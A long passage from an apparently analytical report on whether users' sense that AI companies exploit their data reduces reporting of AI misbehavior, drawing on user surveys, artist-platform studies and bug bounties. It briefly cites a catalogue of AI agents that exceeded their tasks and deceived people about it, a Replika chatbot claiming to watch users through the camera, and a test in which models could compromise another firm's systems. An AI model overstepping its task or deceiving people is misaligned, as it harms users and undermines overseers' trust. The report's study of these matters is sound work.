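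The decision rule suggests which users would post on X instead of reporting to the developer. The user in the earlier example doesn't report to the developer because *D* is 3, which makes the net benefit −1. Posting a cropped screenshot might have a *p* of only 0.02 but an *E* of 2, and cropping might reduce *D* to 0.5. With *B* = 20, *C* = 1 and *R* = 0 as before, the net benefit of posting would be 0.4 + 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the user would post. This could describe someone who resents a company profiting from their chats but doesn't mind strangers seeing one answer. For someone who fears exposure, *D* is higher on X than in the feedback form, so that user tells nobody.

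### How much longer a fix takes

A missing report matters only if it would have led to an earlier fix. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a failure affects 200 chats a day, that users notice it every time and report 1% of cases, and that the developer acts after 10 reports. The developer receives two reports a day and acts after 5 days on average, by which time the failure has affected 1,000 chats. If perceived exploitation halves the reporting rate, the developer acts after 10 days on average, and the failure affects another 1,000 chats.

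Now suppose the failure occurs only in conversations about health and affects 20 chats a day. At a reporting rate of 1%, the developer gets one report every five days and acts after 50 days. If users in these conversations report at a fifth of that rate because they are more protective of their data, the developer gets one report every 25 days and acts after 250 days.

If a failure affects *n* chats a day, users report a share *r* of them and the developer acts after *k* reports, the average wait is $k/(nr)$ days. By then the failure has affected $k/r$ chats, regardless of *n*. At a 1% reporting rate, the health failure takes ten times as long to surface as the general one, but both affect 1,000 chats before the developer acts. At the lower reporting rate, the health failure affects 5,000 chats.

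The developer may do worse than this if it looks for an unusual rate of reports instead of waiting for a fixed number. Dai and colleagues give the example of VAERS, the US system for reporting suspected vaccine side effects, where the signal is a side effect reported more often than usual, such as heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Suppose the developer acts only if it gets 10 reports of the same failure in one month. At the 1% rate, the health failure would average six reports a month and would reach 10 by chance in about one month in twelve. At the lower rate, it would average about one a month and almost never reach 10.

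But both assumed drops in reporting are large. With the 18% drop calculated earlier from UK survey figures, the wait for the more common failure rises only from 5 days to about 6.1, and the failure affects about 220 more chats.

For perceived exploitation to remove four-fifths of the reports from health chats, at least four-fifths of the people who would otherwise report must feel exploited, at least four-fifths of those must think of it in time, and at least four-fifths of those must stay silent as a result. If each share were exactly four-fifths, only about half of the reports would be lost, so the shares would have to be higher still. Health chats may well have a very low reporting rate, but embarrassment could explain much of it, so a developer can't assume that its data terms are to blame.

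A developer could also reply that it doesn't need the missing reports because it can search conversations itself. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue of 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, supports this view. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it, but no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased its traces from the logs. Routine monitoring could therefore catch all 44 if developers applied it.

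The catalogue can't show how much monitoring misses, though, because it probably leaves out failures that only a user noticed. Its compilers found 18 cases in their own tests and 24 in documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies shared the other two anonymously. The compilers also concede that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

Developers also don't always look for incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recount that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran a security test without enough safeguards to stop their models from compromising another AI company's systems. After this became known, developers quickly identified similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. Developers could evidently find such incidents without users' help, but in at least some cases it took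 a public scandal to make them search or disclose what they knew.

Matias and Zhang also argue that open models, which anyone can download, need independent incident reporting. If someone runs such a model on their own computer, the developer can't monitor the conversation and depends entirely on what the user sends. *D* may then be higher too, because the report gives the developer a conversation it didn't already have.

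Monitoring is most likely to replace reports of common failures that leave clear traces in the logs. It helps less when the harm happens after the conversation ends, as when someone follows bad medical advice. OpenAI's replays and mood-reading judges also leave out users who have opted out of training. These users give up the most privacy by clicking thumbs-down. OpenAI is therefore least likely to get their reports and least able to replace them with monitoring.

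## What studies of AI users show

Searches found no experiment that directly tests whether perceived data exploitation makes users less willing to report AI misbehavior. Such an experiment would give people a chatbot with a known fault, tell half of them that the developer will train on whatever they report and the other half that it won't, and count the reports from each group. In the existing studies, researchers asked people why they had or hadn't given feedback, how they felt about hypothetical uses of their chats, or what happened when they complained. These studies offer more evidence that ignorance, effort and a sense of futility keep people from reporting than that data terms do, but few of them covered data terms.

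### An experiment in flagging problems

In the most relevant study of actual flagging, *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to look for and flag problematic or unfair answers from an AI chatbot. Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

This seems to contradict the idea that distrust suppresses reports, but it concerns trust in the chatbot, not in a company's handling of data. Trusting participants may also have noticed fewer faults but flagged just as large a share of those they noticed. And the researchers had asked everyone to look for faults, so nobody needed goodwill towards a developer to flag one.

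In a study covered by the University of Maryland news article *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, participants often failed to find the problems they expected in a chatbot. On average, they trusted it more afterwards, whether or not they had found any. Tolsdorf explains in the article that ordinary users lack effective ways to probe a model, which is probably worst for subtle harms such as implicit bias or manipulation. Users who do not notice such failures cannot report them, whatever the developer's data terms.

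### Why some ChatGPT users gave no feedback

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, about six months after launch. Seventy-eight of them explained why they had never given feedback through ChatGPT itself.

| Reason for giving no feedback | People |
|---|---|
| Didn't know the option existed | 27 (34.6%) |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 (26.9%) |
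| Satisfied, so felt no need | 17 (21.8%) |
| Unsure how to do it | 7 (9.0%) |
| Other | 5 (6.4%) |
| Dissatisfied, but didn't believe feedback would help | 1 (1.3%) |

Seventeen users were satisfied and had little to report. Of the other 61, 34 either didn't know about the feature or didn't know how to use it, and only one chose futility. None of the reasons concerns privacy or data use, so people who didn't report because of concerns about their data probably chose "Other", which only five did. Some could also be among the 21 who lacked time or interest, since each person gave only one reason and "not interested" is broad.

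The larger problem is that the survey reached few people who don't give feedback, and their silence is what needs explaining. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited through social media, forums for AI enthusiasts and Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. On Prolific, they first screened people with questions about chatbot use and feedback. Of the final sample, 84.2% had given feedback in ChatGPT at least once. By comparison, *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, though that figure counts comments typed into the chat, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

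The survey is more informative about people who do report. Among the 152 who had written comments, the most common motive was to contribute to AI development. It scored 159 on a count that gave extra weight to each person's main motive, while expressing social or ethical concerns scored 32, the lowest of the listed motives. This supports the suggestion that many reports come from goodwill. Many of these people probably didn't mind OpenAI learning from their feedback, since that was why they gave it. They might lose that motive if they came to believe the company was exploiting them, but a single survey can't show whether they would, because most of them still had it.

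Only 17 of the 152 had heard back from OpenAI, and 29% agreed that the company had addressed their reason for writing. Yet 79% of all respondents thought they were likely to give feedback in the future.

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of AI chatbots and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Privacy is not among them, but the researchers organised their findings around the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which describe how people cooperate in conversation, and a worry about who keeps the transcript doesn't fit easily into them. They were also interested in corrections that help the chatbot finish a task, which a user may be happy to type without wanting to contact the developer.

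### How eBay users reacted to a privacy notice

Frik and colleagues had 13 eBay users try a mock-up feedback tool, then showed them its privacy notice. Everyone found it generally clear, though some said they would be unlikely to read it in real life. The notice mostly didn't change how they felt about eBay collecting feedback.

The researchers also showed participants a form with a switch for withholding their user ID. Most were not very concerned about being identifiable, and some preferred it because eBay could then contact them with questions. A few doubted that the switch would work and expected eBay to get their data anyway.

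One participant reacted roughly as the argument predicts and was displeased that eBay would receive a record of the session, especially as it was unclear how far back the record went. Most of the others thought the record would help eBay fix the problem. Doubts that product teams would read feedback or fix anything seem to have been more common than objections to the record. Trying a tool designed specifically for AI features made participants more confident that eBay would use what they sent.

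These results are weak evidence that privacy notices are harmless. The participants were reporting imaginary faults in shopping features, so they had no embarrassing conversation to hand over. They had also agreed to share their screens in a recorded, hour-long video call for $50, which someone anxious about their data might well refuse. Thirteen people are also too few to rule out a fairly common reaction. If a notice would deter one user in ten, a random group of 13 would still have about a 25% chance of including none of those users.

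Frik and colleagues' review of existing products, which included ratings by 24 eBay staff, gives a better reason to think that data terms rarely deter a quick click. Most of the products did not indicate what would happen to the feedback or who would see it. Any notice usually appeared only after the user had clicked a thumb icon, and sometimes after the vote had been submitted. The researchers also criticised wording such as "your feedback will help improve the model" for describing a benefit to the company instead of to the user. Someone who already feels exploited may read that wording as a request for free work.

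### Which data terms people object to

Two studies used vignettes, short invented scenarios whose details the researchers vary, to find out which uses of chat data people mind.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 300 US ChatGPT users each rated 30 scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6 on a 100-point scale. Ratings were 4.2 points lower when users had not been told about the data collection than when they had been asked for consent in advance. They were 2.0 points lower if personally identifying information was left in, and 1.4 points lower if the conversations were not anonymized. These differences are small, given that ratings typically varied by about 31 points.

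There was no detectable difference in how users rated sharing their chats with a big tech company, a hospital or a charity. They also rated sharing for training future AI models about the same as sharing for advertising or for studying the risks of AI. This is some evidence against the idea that users mainly resent companies profiting from their chats, because people who felt that way should have objected more to an advertiser than to a charity. These users disliked almost all sharing, particularly when it was secret. But the researchers compared training only with other uses of the data, not with leaving the data unused, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to training.

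The same participants were fairly willing to let chatbots use their chat history in return for more personalized answers (62.9 out of 100, where 50 is neutral), but not their e-mail (16.6). So their refusal to trade other personal data for a $200 subscription didn't extend to chat history, which is most of what users share when they report AI misbehavior.

In the second study, *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 people whether they would join research projects that involved talking to a chatbot, instead of asking them for ratings. Each person read 12 project descriptions with different data terms, and on average they agreed to join 61.4% of the projects.

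Anonymization had by far the strongest effect. People were least willing to join when the researchers would link the conversation to their name and e-mail address, and most willing when nobody could trace it back to them. Storage time mattered less. Participants were less willing to accept indefinite storage than two months, but the researchers found no significant difference between two months and four years. If reporting works the same way, Anthropic's five-year limit for feedback may deter few people, and a policy with no stated limit may deter more. Participants were also less willing to discuss medical advice than film recommendations, which fits the suspicion that health chats have an unusually low reporting rate.

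Training the model on people's data did not make them less willing to join the project. They were more willing to join if their data would be used to tailor the model's answers to them than if it would not be used to improve the model. Using the data to make the model more accurate had no clear effect on willingness, but people considered it more appropriate than no training. Whether the chatbot came from OpenAI or the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, made no difference.

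Together, the two studies suggest that people care more about being identified than about who profits. That would make fear of exposure a bigger obstacle to reporting than perceived exploitation. But neither study involved a fault, a complaint or a developer that had let the user down. People also volunteer for research projects, and Alzughbi and colleagues recruited people who had already taken part in at least ten studies on Prolific. Such people are used to exchanging data for small payments, while a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-down isn't paid.

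### Concern that doesn't change behavior

A study that found strong objections to training on user data would not show whether people act on them. Most people in the 300-person survey considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and 35% their personal finances. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Participants believed that their data went to the provider to improve its service, but only a few had changed privacy settings such as the training opt-out.

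*Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap among 41 people, mostly university students and staff. Participants who knew about privacy risks did not consistently withhold personal details from a chatbot. However, the researchers had promised to anonymize the conversations and keep them from outside AI companies, so speaking freely was reasonable.

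This gap between concern and behavior is a serious objection to the argument, because people who tell ChatGPT about an illness despite worrying about privacy may be just as willing to click thumbs-down. But describing symptoms gets them an answer within seconds, while reporting a bad answer will probably never benefit them. A privacy concern too weak to stop someone from using a chatbot could therefore still stop them from reporting its faults.

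*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about harm from AI, counts 74,000 posts about privacy. Some are by users who felt "horror" on discovering that companies were training AI on their data, or who had opted out and found that an update had reset the setting. These posts show that perceived exploitation exists outside opinion polls and can make people complain, but the complaints are about data use, not AI misbehavior.

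### Companion users who tried to report

People who use chatbots as friends or partners have some of the most private conversations, so they are a good group to study for this effect. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 of these users in November 2025 for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. The participants used specialised companion services such as Replika and Nomi.AI or general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

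A few participants who had tried to report harmful experiences described deflection, blame or silence. One said that the company behind a companion service deleted negative posts, and that its lead developer told users who raised problems in the forum that they must have prompted the behavior themselves. Another got a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested that the user had probably tried to jailbreak the chatbot. A third had filed a disability-rights complaint against OpenAI and heard nothing for more than a month. A fourth saw how confrontational Nomi.AI's developers were towards people who posted about real problems and left the service, choosing what Hirschman calls exit over voice.

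None of these people blamed data terms for a failed report. Many participants knew about the risks to their data but had resigned themselves to them. One said, "That genie is out of the bottle." The participant who described the forum was more careful and advised against giving a chatbot your real name or real information, but still tried to report the chatbot's behavior. Caution about data doesn't necessarily stop people from reporting, because someone who keeps identifying details out of a conversation has less to lose by handing it over later.

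Privacy fears can even lead users to complain when the chatbot itself causes those fears. In *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika users' reviews, 111 reviews (13.9%) raised concerns about privacy, the app's effect on minors or unsettling remarks by the chatbot. Some users said Replika claimed to be watching them through their camera.

Eom and colleagues recruited participants from Reddit communities for people with AI companions, so almost everyone they interviewed was still using one. Anyone who had quit in disgust over a company's use of their intimate conversations was unlikely to be in those communities. The interviews are good evidence that companies' responses can discourage reporting, but they can't show how often that happens or how many people never tried to report anything.

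### What a decisive experiment would need

An experiment would avoid the main weaknesses of these studies. Researchers could count reports instead of relying on what people say they would do. They could also assign data terms at random, so that the groups noticed about the same number of faults and contained about the same number of privacy-conscious people. They would still need to ask participants afterwards whether they had felt exploited, because some people don't read notices and others don't believe them.

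An experiment wouldn't need many participants to detect a large effect. Suppose 40% of participants report a planted fault when the developer promises not to train on reports, and half as many do when it might. With about 80 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 700 in each group if reporting fell by only 18%, to about 33%, which is the relative drop calculated earlier from UK survey figures. The volunteers would still be people willing to join a study, and reporting a planted fault in a borrowed chatbot wouldn't expose anything about their marriage or health.

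A developer could run a more realistic version by showing different terms to randomly chosen users when they open the feedback form. If people normally report 1% of the failures they notice, detecting an 18% drop would take about 44,000 noticed failures in each group, or roughly 800 reports in all. A service with hundreds of millions of users could probably collect that many reports within days. Outside researchers would need the company's help, because it controls the form and receives the reports.

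## How contributors react when their work trains AI

Photographers and artists who post their work online, like users who could report AI misbehavior, can give a company something useful or keep it to themselves. Researchers have counted what these contributors posted before and after a platform released their work for AI training or introduced an AI tool that might use it, and contributions fell each time. But artists have worries that a ChatGPT user who gets a wrong answer doesn't have, so we can't assume that reports would fall by as much.

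### Photographers with pictures in a training set

In 2020, Unsplash, a large website for free stock photos, released 25,000 of its images for training commercial AI. Alexander Staub, Christian Peukert and colleagues compared photographers who had pictures in the release with those who had none. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary of the study by the business school Esade, reports that photographers with pictures in the release later uploaded about 40% fewer new images than the others and were significantly more likely to leave Unsplash.

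The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose photographers in both groups uploaded 12 pictures a month before the release, and afterwards those outside the release uploaded 10 and those in it uploaded 6. The fall from 12 to 10 presumably has other causes, so photographers in the release would probably have fallen to 10 without it. They uploaded 6, which is 40% fewer.

The 40% estimate assumes that photographers inside and outside the release would otherwise have changed in the same way. This is plausible because the two groups behaved similarly before the release. But it would be wrong if Unsplash happened to pick photographers at the peak of their activity, who would have slowed down anyway. And if photographers outside the release heard about it and cut back too, the true effect is larger than 40%.

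Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, and so did people with more pictures in the release. The drop also grew after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion and other image generators became widely available. Photographers in the release were three times more likely than others to join Unsplash+, a paid service that keeps images out of AI training. Many also used Instagram, but their activity there did not change significantly. So they don't seem to have given up photography or moved to Instagram, although those who already posted everything there could have switched without posting more.

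The researchers also estimate that, over three years, the release made new images about 4% less varied and 2.5% more repetitive. A loss of variety could matter more for reports than for photos, because a single report may be a developer's only warning of a rare fault, while repeated reports of a common fault add little.

### Artists on platforms that added image generators

On November 11, 2022, the art-sharing website DeviantArt introduced an image generator called DreamUp and put all the art on the site into its training data by default. Artists could opt out. Two days later, DeviantArt announced that it had reversed the default, but many artists had already deactivated their accounts or stopped posting, to prevent what they saw as theft.

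Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, collected the posting histories of 6,835 artists whose work DeviantArt had featured on its daily page. Lin compared digital artists, who draw on a computer or tablet, with craft artists, who make things like jewelry and dolls. Among artists who did not use AI, digital artists' monthly posts fell 21% relative to craft artists' after DreamUp arrived. The 1,467 artists Lin could follow on Instagram showed no such drop there. The quality of the work they still posted on DeviantArt, judged by how it did on Instagram, did not change either.

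The method is the same as in the Unsplash study, but the comparison measures something different because the craft artists' work had also entered the training data by default. If both groups resented that equally, the 21% reflects only the extra reaction of people whose work a generator could imitate. The sample included only artists who had stayed active, so it may leave out some who quit in protest. It also leaves out the 11% of artists who took up AI. Among them, those already on the site posted 55% to 60% more.

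*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) studied two Chinese platforms that took opposite stances on generative AI. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art on February 22, 2023, and Lofter launched an image generator for profile pictures on March 6. Activity rose on Graffiti Kingdom and fell on Lofter.

Each platform's decision affected all its members on the same day, so there were no unaffected members to compare them with. The researchers instead compared newer members with older ones at the same stage of membership. For example, they matched people who had joined Lofter 20 months before the launch with people who had joined 23 to 27 months before it. The older members had passed their 20th month before the generator existed, so their uploads at that stage indicate what the newer members would have done without it. This works only if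 successive groups of members would otherwise upload at similar rates at the same stage. As a check, the researchers compared the same people's uploads in 2022 and 2023, and again found a fall on Lofter and a rise on Graffiti Kingdom.

The study's *Online Appendix A Platform AI Policies* estimates changes in the logarithm of uploads plus one for six months after each decision, so the percentage change depends on how much a person normally posts. For someone who would have posted four works a month, the estimates imply about 14% fewer uploads on Lofter in the second month and 9% fewer in the sixth. On Graffiti Kingdom, they imply roughly 3% to 4% more. Some of that increase may have come from artists leaving Lofter, since artists who used several platforms were among those who cut back most there.

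Lofter said on launch day that the tool had not been trained on its users' work. It took the tool offline two days later and apologised twice, but uploads were still lower six months on. Artists may not have believed the statement about training, in which case a false belief did lasting damage, or they may have believed it and been worried about something else.

### Resentment, fear of replacement and lost income

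A contributor may withhold work because they resent what an AI company has already taken, because they fear that an AI will replace them, or because an AI has already cost them customers. Only the resentment is a response to perceived data exploitation. A company could ease it by asking for consent or paying for the data, but an artist who fears replacement would still have to compete with the finished model.

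Huang and colleagues looked for reasons in the creators' own posts, where the three main concerns were replacement, the low quality of AI art and copyright infringement. Only the copyright concern is close to perceived exploitation, while the complaint about quality is closer to a general dislike of AI. The researchers conclude that artists were reacting to what each decision implied about AI's role and the platform's commitment to human artists. In NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026), they add that such choices signal to people how much a company will value their contributions. The increase on Graffiti Kingdom supports this reading, because a ban on uploading AI images reduces competition from them but doesn't stop anyone from training a model on the artists' work.

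Competition also matters when data terms are not the issue. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, another art-sharing site, after the launch of an AI image generator. Illustrators cut their uploads more if they drew subjects that had become common in AI images, such as characters from a particular franchise. Those more exposed to AI also avoided the tags often used on AI images and drew a wider range of subjects. They seem to have been trying to limit their losses, which they would have had little reason to do if they only resented the use of their data.

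Lost income is a less likely explanation on DeviantArt. Well-known artists there can earn tens of thousands of dollars a month, but Lin found no evidence that AI art had drawn audiences away from artists who didn't use it. Lin suggests they may have feared future imitation or been expressing frustration that AI models were stealing their ideas.

The Unsplash study is the best evidence for resentment. A model trained on the 25,000 images would compete with every photographer on the site, so general fear of AI, or sales already lost to it, should have affected photographers about equally whether or not their pictures were in the release. The drop also began before capable image generators were widely available. These photographers were already giving their pictures away, so lack of payment alone can't explain the drop.

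Even here, other motives are possible, because nobody asked the photographers why they left or uploaded less. Some may have feared that a model would copy their style, and the stronger reaction among professionals suggests that money played some part.

### Giving up money to teach an AI fairness

Knowing that an AI will learn from their choices can also make people more willing to correct it. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

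In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and reminded them during the game with a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 heard nothing about training. The group told about the training rejected significantly more unfair offers, while the two groups treated fair offers alike.

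They might simply have wanted better offers in the later session, which had larger bonuses. So in a second experiment, the researchers told 107 people that only others would meet the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than a control group of 101, and its rejection rate did not differ significantly from that of the 127 people who expected to meet the AI themselves.

Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average across 24 rounds. The researchers acknowledge that people might be less generous with more at stake. But the small stakes make the experiment easier to compare with clicking thumbs-down, which also takes little effort and tells the developer that the model behaved badly.

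Treiman and colleagues followed this up with five experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from Washington University in St. Louis (WashU). People who had trained the AI kept up their changed behavior even after learning that their choices no longer trained it.

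The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Some may have hoped that others would return the favor by training a fair AI for them. The webcam picture may also have made people feel watched and want to seem principled. According to WashU, Treiman was running further experiments on motives when the 2024 results came out.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that people dislike training AI as such. But participants had to respond to every offer, so they could not withhold their data, only change what the AI learned from it. The game also involved nothing private and gave them no obvious reason to think a company was profiting at their expense. The results therefore apply more to users who approve of training and want later models to learn from a failure than to users who feel exploited.

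People who know that an AI is learning from them can also teach it the wrong things. Treiman and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 and shut down within 16 hours because users deliberately trained it to be racist and sexist. A resentful user might send false feedback, which could do more harm than sending none.

### From uploads to reports

Most users have less reason to withhold a report than an artist has to withhold a picture. A report about a wrong train time won't help build a system that replaces the user at work, and it may lead to a fix that benefits them. In the decision rule, *D*, the loss the user perceives in handing over the data, is smaller than it is for an artist, and *pB*, the expected value of a fix, may be larger. The stronger reaction among professional photographers also suggests that the effect would be weaker among people with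 no income at stake.

Users give up much less by not reporting AI misbehavior than artists do by withholding their work. Artists who stop posting on DeviantArt can lose an audience, commissions and perhaps job offers, and many stopped anyway. A ChatGPT user who doesn't click thumbs-down loses only a tiny chance of a fix, so even mild resentment could stop them from reporting. Reporting can also expose a private conversation, whereas the photographers and artists had already made their work public.

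However, users who click a feedback button have much less time to think about training than artists who spend days on a picture. DeviantArt's artists were also reacting to a loud public controversy, and no similar controversy has drawn attention to the feedback button's terms.

The earlier estimate of an 18% loss assumed that every UK chatbot user who knew about training would report half as often. If those users instead cut their reports by 40%, as the Unsplash photographers cut their uploads, the developer would lose about 14% of its reports. The true loss could be much lower, because few of these users have a livelihood to protect. But the 40% average probably includes some photographers who never learned of the release, so those who did may have cut their uploads by more.

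*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, a theoretical paper, gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. In its model, people contribute to improve something everyone shares, but each is tempted to leave the work to others. When an AI trained on their contributions can produce similar ones, people become more willing to make the contributions that take more effort. If the same holds for reporting, public-spirited users would have more reason to write detailed reports of uncommon faults once automated monitoring catches the common ones. But this argument assumes that users want to help, and perceived exploitation may destroy that goodwill.

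The comparison with artists is closest for people whose reports contain skilled work. A programmer who sends a coding agent's developer a full session, including their own solution to a hard problem, may be helping train a tool that competes with them. Security researchers who earn their living from bug bounties have even more at stake, which helps explain the dispute over whether the bounty platform HackerOne trained AI on their submissions.

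## Bug bounties: pay, legal safety and ownership of the report

Unlike the feedback button, a bug bounty pays people for their reports, so bounties can help show whether payment keeps people reporting when they are suspicious of how a company will use their work.

### From submission to payment

A company that runs a bounty first publishes its scope, which lists the systems outsiders may test and the types of flaw it will pay for. According to *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a researcher then submits a report, reviewers check whether the flaw is real, the company fixes it, and the researcher receives a reward that depends on how serious the flaw was. Invalid, trivial or out-of-scope reports earn nothing, and duplicates of earlier reports usually earn nothing either.

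Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to receive reports and pay researchers. HackerOne's (2026) terms for researchers allow pseudonyms, but anyone who wants a reward has to supply details such as their real name, home address and an identification document. In that respect, researchers give up more personal data than a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-down. But the report describes a company's system and rarely contains anything about the researcher's private life.

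### What keeps researchers submitting

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their participation in bounties. Another 159 hunters rated the importance of the resulting 54 factors. The researchers also interviewed 24 hunters.

They converted the ratings into a "worth" score for each factor. If two factors have scores $w_1$ and $w_2$, the chance that a hunter ranks the first above the second is $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$. The scores can be compared only within a group.

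| Group | Factor | Rank in group | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Money | 1 of 10 | 0.191 |
| Benefits | Learning | 2 of 10 | 0.170 |
| Benefits | Legal safe harbor | 4 of 10 | 0.118 |
| Benefits | Altruism | 8 of 10 | 0.062 |
| Choosing a program | Scope | 1 of 15 | 0.156 |
| Choosing a program | Expected reward | 2 of 15 | 0.120 |
| Challenges | Slow or missing responses | 1 of 16 | 0.130 |
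| Challenges | Disappointing decisions on reports | 2 of 16 | 0.120 |
| Challenges | Legal threats | 15 of 16 | 0.028 |

Money ranks first among the benefits, but a hunter would rank it above learning only about 53% of the time, and above altruism about 75% of the time.

Both of the biggest challenges concern what happens after a hunter submits a report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) also lists delayed responses, disputes over severity and limited feedback as consistent sources of frustration in earlier research. Similarly, the AI companion users who reported harm were met with silence or blame.

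Some of the hunters' complaints come close to perceived exploitation. Five of the 24 interviewees suspected that companies trick hunters to avoid paying them. One described companies that fix the bug, downgrade its severity, pay less than expected and then stop replying. Two interviewees said they might not report a potential bug, to avoid an argument about whether it was in scope.

None of the 54 factors concerns a company reusing reports to build its own products, although the first group could list anything they liked. But the hunters made those lists in 2019, before anyone was selling AI agents that could do their job. Akgul and colleagues also recruited active bounty hunters, so they probably missed those who had quit because they felt cheated.

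### Safe harbor

Researchers who probe a company's systems without permission risk a lawsuit or prosecution. Many companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue, ban or otherwise punish people who look for and report flaws in good faith. Only 4 of the 56 hunters in the listing survey named it as a benefit, but the larger group ranked it fourth. Of the 24 interviewees, 16 considered bounties without a safe harbor risky, and 6 would not take part in them. Legal threats may rank so low among the challenges partly because many hunters already work under a safe harbor.

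Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued for extending this protection to AI research in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). AI companies' terms of service ban many of the techniques needed to test a model's safeguards. The bans are meant to stop misuse, but they also make honest researchers fear being sued or losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues propose a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could abuse these protections by claiming to be testing the model. To address this, they suggest, among other things, letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers, so that the company doesn't have to judge everyone's motives itself.

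*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for disclosure programs that accept reports of a broad range of AI flaws, not just security vulnerabilities, and protect the people who report them. It also calls for a way to share reports among developers, because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on another's.

On January 20, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorized, take no legal action, waive some of its terms of service and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

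In the decision rule, a safe harbor reduces *R*, the risk of punishment. This could help a chatbot user who fears a ban because the conversation they want to report also contains a jailbreak. The safe harbor does not reduce *D*, the loss a user perceives in handing over the data.

### The HackerOne dispute

Six days later, HackerOne (2026) announced a product that made some researchers worry about that loss. Agentic PTaaS (penetration testing as a service) uses AI agents and human experts to find weaknesses in a customer's systems by attacking them with permission. The press release described the agents as "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence" that drew on years of testing real companies' systems.

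It did not explain what this intelligence consisted of. Researchers had been sending reports through HackerOne for more than a decade, often with working code and exact steps for an attack. Some now asked whether those reports had been used to train their own competitor.

According to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*, which summarises a story in The Register, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, denied that the company trains generative AI on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through other companies. She said its AI system, Hai, was there to speed up checks and rewards, not to replace researchers. The rival platforms Intigriti and Bugcrowd also said that they don't train AI models on researchers' data.

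HackerOne's later publications are more detailed. Singh and Prins (2026), in *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, promise that the company will not train, fine-tune "or otherwise improve" generative AI models with confidential customer or researcher data. They add that the company's AI suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, may not keep the data or train on it. HackerOne's *H1 Continuous Testing & Agentic Pentest* extends the promise to AI agents. It attributes the company's "security intelligence" to methods that experts develop through research and experience, without reusing confidential reports. On this account, the agents follow methods that these experts wrote down.

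The argument then turned to whether this is very different from training. Training on a report changes the numbers inside a model that determine its answers. Hai instead reads reports while it works on a task, which leaves those numbers unchanged. HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust* gives the example of a customer who asks how its team handled similar reports in the past. Hai looks up the old reports that the customer has permission to see and uses them in its answer. Results from earlier AI-assisted tests can also shape later tests for the same customer. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, a commentary on the dispute, argues that it would be wrong to call this training, but that it would also go too far to say reports have no influence on HackerOne's AI.

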